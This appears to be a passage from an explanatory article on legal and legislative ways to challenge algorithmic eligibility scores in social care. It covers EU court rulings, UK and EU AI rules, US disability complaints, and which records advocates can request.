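European data protection law can help where an agency says its algorithm is only advisory. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a score produced by one organisation for another could be such a decision. A lender had refused a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions.

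The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise an applicant might get an explanation from neither organisation, since the lender makes the decision but doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. A similar problem arises when a council buys scores from a software firm, but the ruling was about contracts, and a court would have to extend its reasoning to social care.

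Much would depend on how often staff depart from the score. Researchers cited by the Associated Press found that Allegheny's screeners disagreed with the AFST about a third of the time. A European agency whose staff did the same could plausibly deny that they drew strongly on the score. An agency whose staff never depart from it, or aren't allowed to, would have a much weaker argument. A log of when staff override the score is therefore legal evidence as well as a management tool.

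The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, came in February 2025. A phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. A company may be able to meet this duty by showing how different personal data would have changed the result, but not by just handing over a formula. If it claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which will decide what the person may see.

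That kind of explanation would have answered the question on which Bessey's appeal failed. An assessor might write, "You scored 48. If we had recorded that you need help every night, you would have scored 53, and the next payment level starts at 50." The person would then know which answer to dispute, and also where the boundary is. But the ruling would not require the agency to justify setting the boundary at 50.

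UK courts may take these rulings into account but need not follow them, and UK law has since moved away from the European rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, allows such decisions more widely. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The Act treats a decision as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement", which is arguably the case when a worker can only confirm that a form is complete.

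Tighter limits still apply when a decision uses especially sensitive data, including health data. Almost every assessment of care needs uses health data, so the relaxation should matter less in social care than in fields such as lending. People can also ask a UK council for the personal data it holds about them, which should normally include any score. The council can withhold social work records if disclosure would be likely to cause serious harm. A request for personal data won't usually produce the cut-off, so people usually need to make a freedom of information request to get it.

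### The EU's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act will add duties that don't depend on whether a person made the final decision. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw that support. Suppliers must manage the risks, check the quality of their data and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. An AI system that sets home care support should count as high-risk. A tool that picks families for investigation fits less clearly, because an investigation isn't a benefit.

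These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July. The new date for this group of systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. People challenging a care cut made before then will have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

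### Civil rights complaints

In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that lawyers in the US Justice Department's Civil Rights Division were examining the AFST. Complaints the previous autumn had raised the possibility that it discriminated against families with disabilities. If treatment for a mental illness raises a family's score, the county may investigate parents because they are ill and sought help. No finding, settlement or lawsuit against the county appears to have been made public, and neither the department's review nor the lack of public action shows whether the tool broke the law.

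A retraining test like the ACLU's would be strong evidence for such a complaint. If removing behavioural health records barely changed the model's accuracy but sent far fewer investigators to disabled parents, the county would find it hard to explain why it needed those records. If accuracy fell sharply, the county would have a better defence, but it would still have to show that the model was predicting danger rather than the county's past treatment of disabled parents. Federal enforcement has become less likely for complaints that rely only on unequal effects, because an executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give them low priority.

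People can also use disability law to challenge the amount of support itself. Sixteen named plaintiffs in the Idaho case claimed that their reduced budgets put them at serious risk of having to live in an institution, which can amount to unlawful discrimination. This argument doesn't depend on how the state calculated the budget, because even a transparent formula could give someone too little to stay at home. But each person must prove their own risk, so the argument is harder to use for thousands of people at once than a claim about a faulty notice.

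### What legislators can change

Nebraska's legislature has obtained figures that no individual appeal would produce. The law required the Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services to report to it on the new assessment in August 2026. Of 4,570 people reassessed by May, 53 per cent stayed in the same funding tier, 24 per cent moved up and 17 per cent moved down. Under the old assessment, only 10 per cent of renewals had led to a lower tier. The department argues that the comparison is unfair because people rarely asked for a new assessment when their needs fell. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain a cut for somebody whose needs stayed the same, which is what Bessey's lawyers say happened to him.

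Counts of people moving up and down can't show whether spending rose or fell, because the sums involved differ. Bessey's reduction was nearly $68,000 a year, and other changes may be much smaller. Legislators should ask for total authorised budgets before and after the change, along with the tier boundaries. They may find a trade-off that some of them would defend. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that the new assessment came alongside a push to clear a decades-old waiting list, and that 717 more people have since gained access to services. If smaller budgets for some people helped to pay for this, the department should say so.

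Nebraska's 2026 law LB958 also led the department to complete manuals for its assessments. Supervisors now review every assessment that would lower a person's tier or reduce their services, which favours protection over saving money. But they check whether the records support the answers, so the review would not catch a badly placed boundary between tiers.

Legislators can also take away money that a court case has protected. In 2026 Idaho's legislature cut payments to companies that support disabled people at home by $21.8 million a year, according to News From The States. Some lawmakers argued that earlier pay rises were meant for the new budget system, which was never introduced. Together with an earlier reduction, the cut lowered payment rates by 10 per cent. If a provider closes, the people it supported may get little benefit from the budgets the lawsuit protected.

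### What to ask for

A family advocate can start with the person's own file, a journalist can use public records law, and a lawyer in a court case may be able to compel disclosure. Public records laws generally cover documents that already exist, so a request for "the cut-off in use each month since January 2020, and any email or paper approving a change" is better than a request for an explanation of the policy. The agency's chosen settings and savings forecasts are best requested separately from the supplier's code.

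The documents are stronger evidence when read together. Suppose an agency raised its cut-off from 16 to 18 in March, a month after the number of investigators fell from 40 to 30. If no evidence about risk had changed, the timing would strongly suggest that the agency chose the cut-off to fit the number of cases its staff could handle, and an email giving staffing as the reason would prove it.

| Ask for | What it would prove | What it would leave open |
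|---|---|---|
| The person's score, the label staff saw, and every version of the answers | Whether staff used wrong information or changed an answer | Whether the cut-off is fair |
| The exact training target and the years of data | Whether the model predicts harm or the agency's own past decisions | How much past budgets affected those decisions |
| Every cut-off, with dates, reasons, approvals and outcomes just above and below it | Who moved the line, and the price it implied | Whether the price is morally acceptable |
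| Every version of the points-to-money table, with local care prices | Whether the same recorded needs now buy less support | Whether the original amount was enough |
| The override rules, and counts of requests, approvals and refusals by direction | Whether staff can correct the score, and whether increases are harder to get than reductions | Which requests were justified |
| Monthly figures for staff, visits, foster places, budgets and waiting lists | Whether changes in the cut-off followed changes in capacity | Whether the agency could have found more money |
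| Tests of accuracy and adequacy, and the date of the last update | What the agency knew about errors, or that it never checked | How often the tool is wrong now, if the tests are old |
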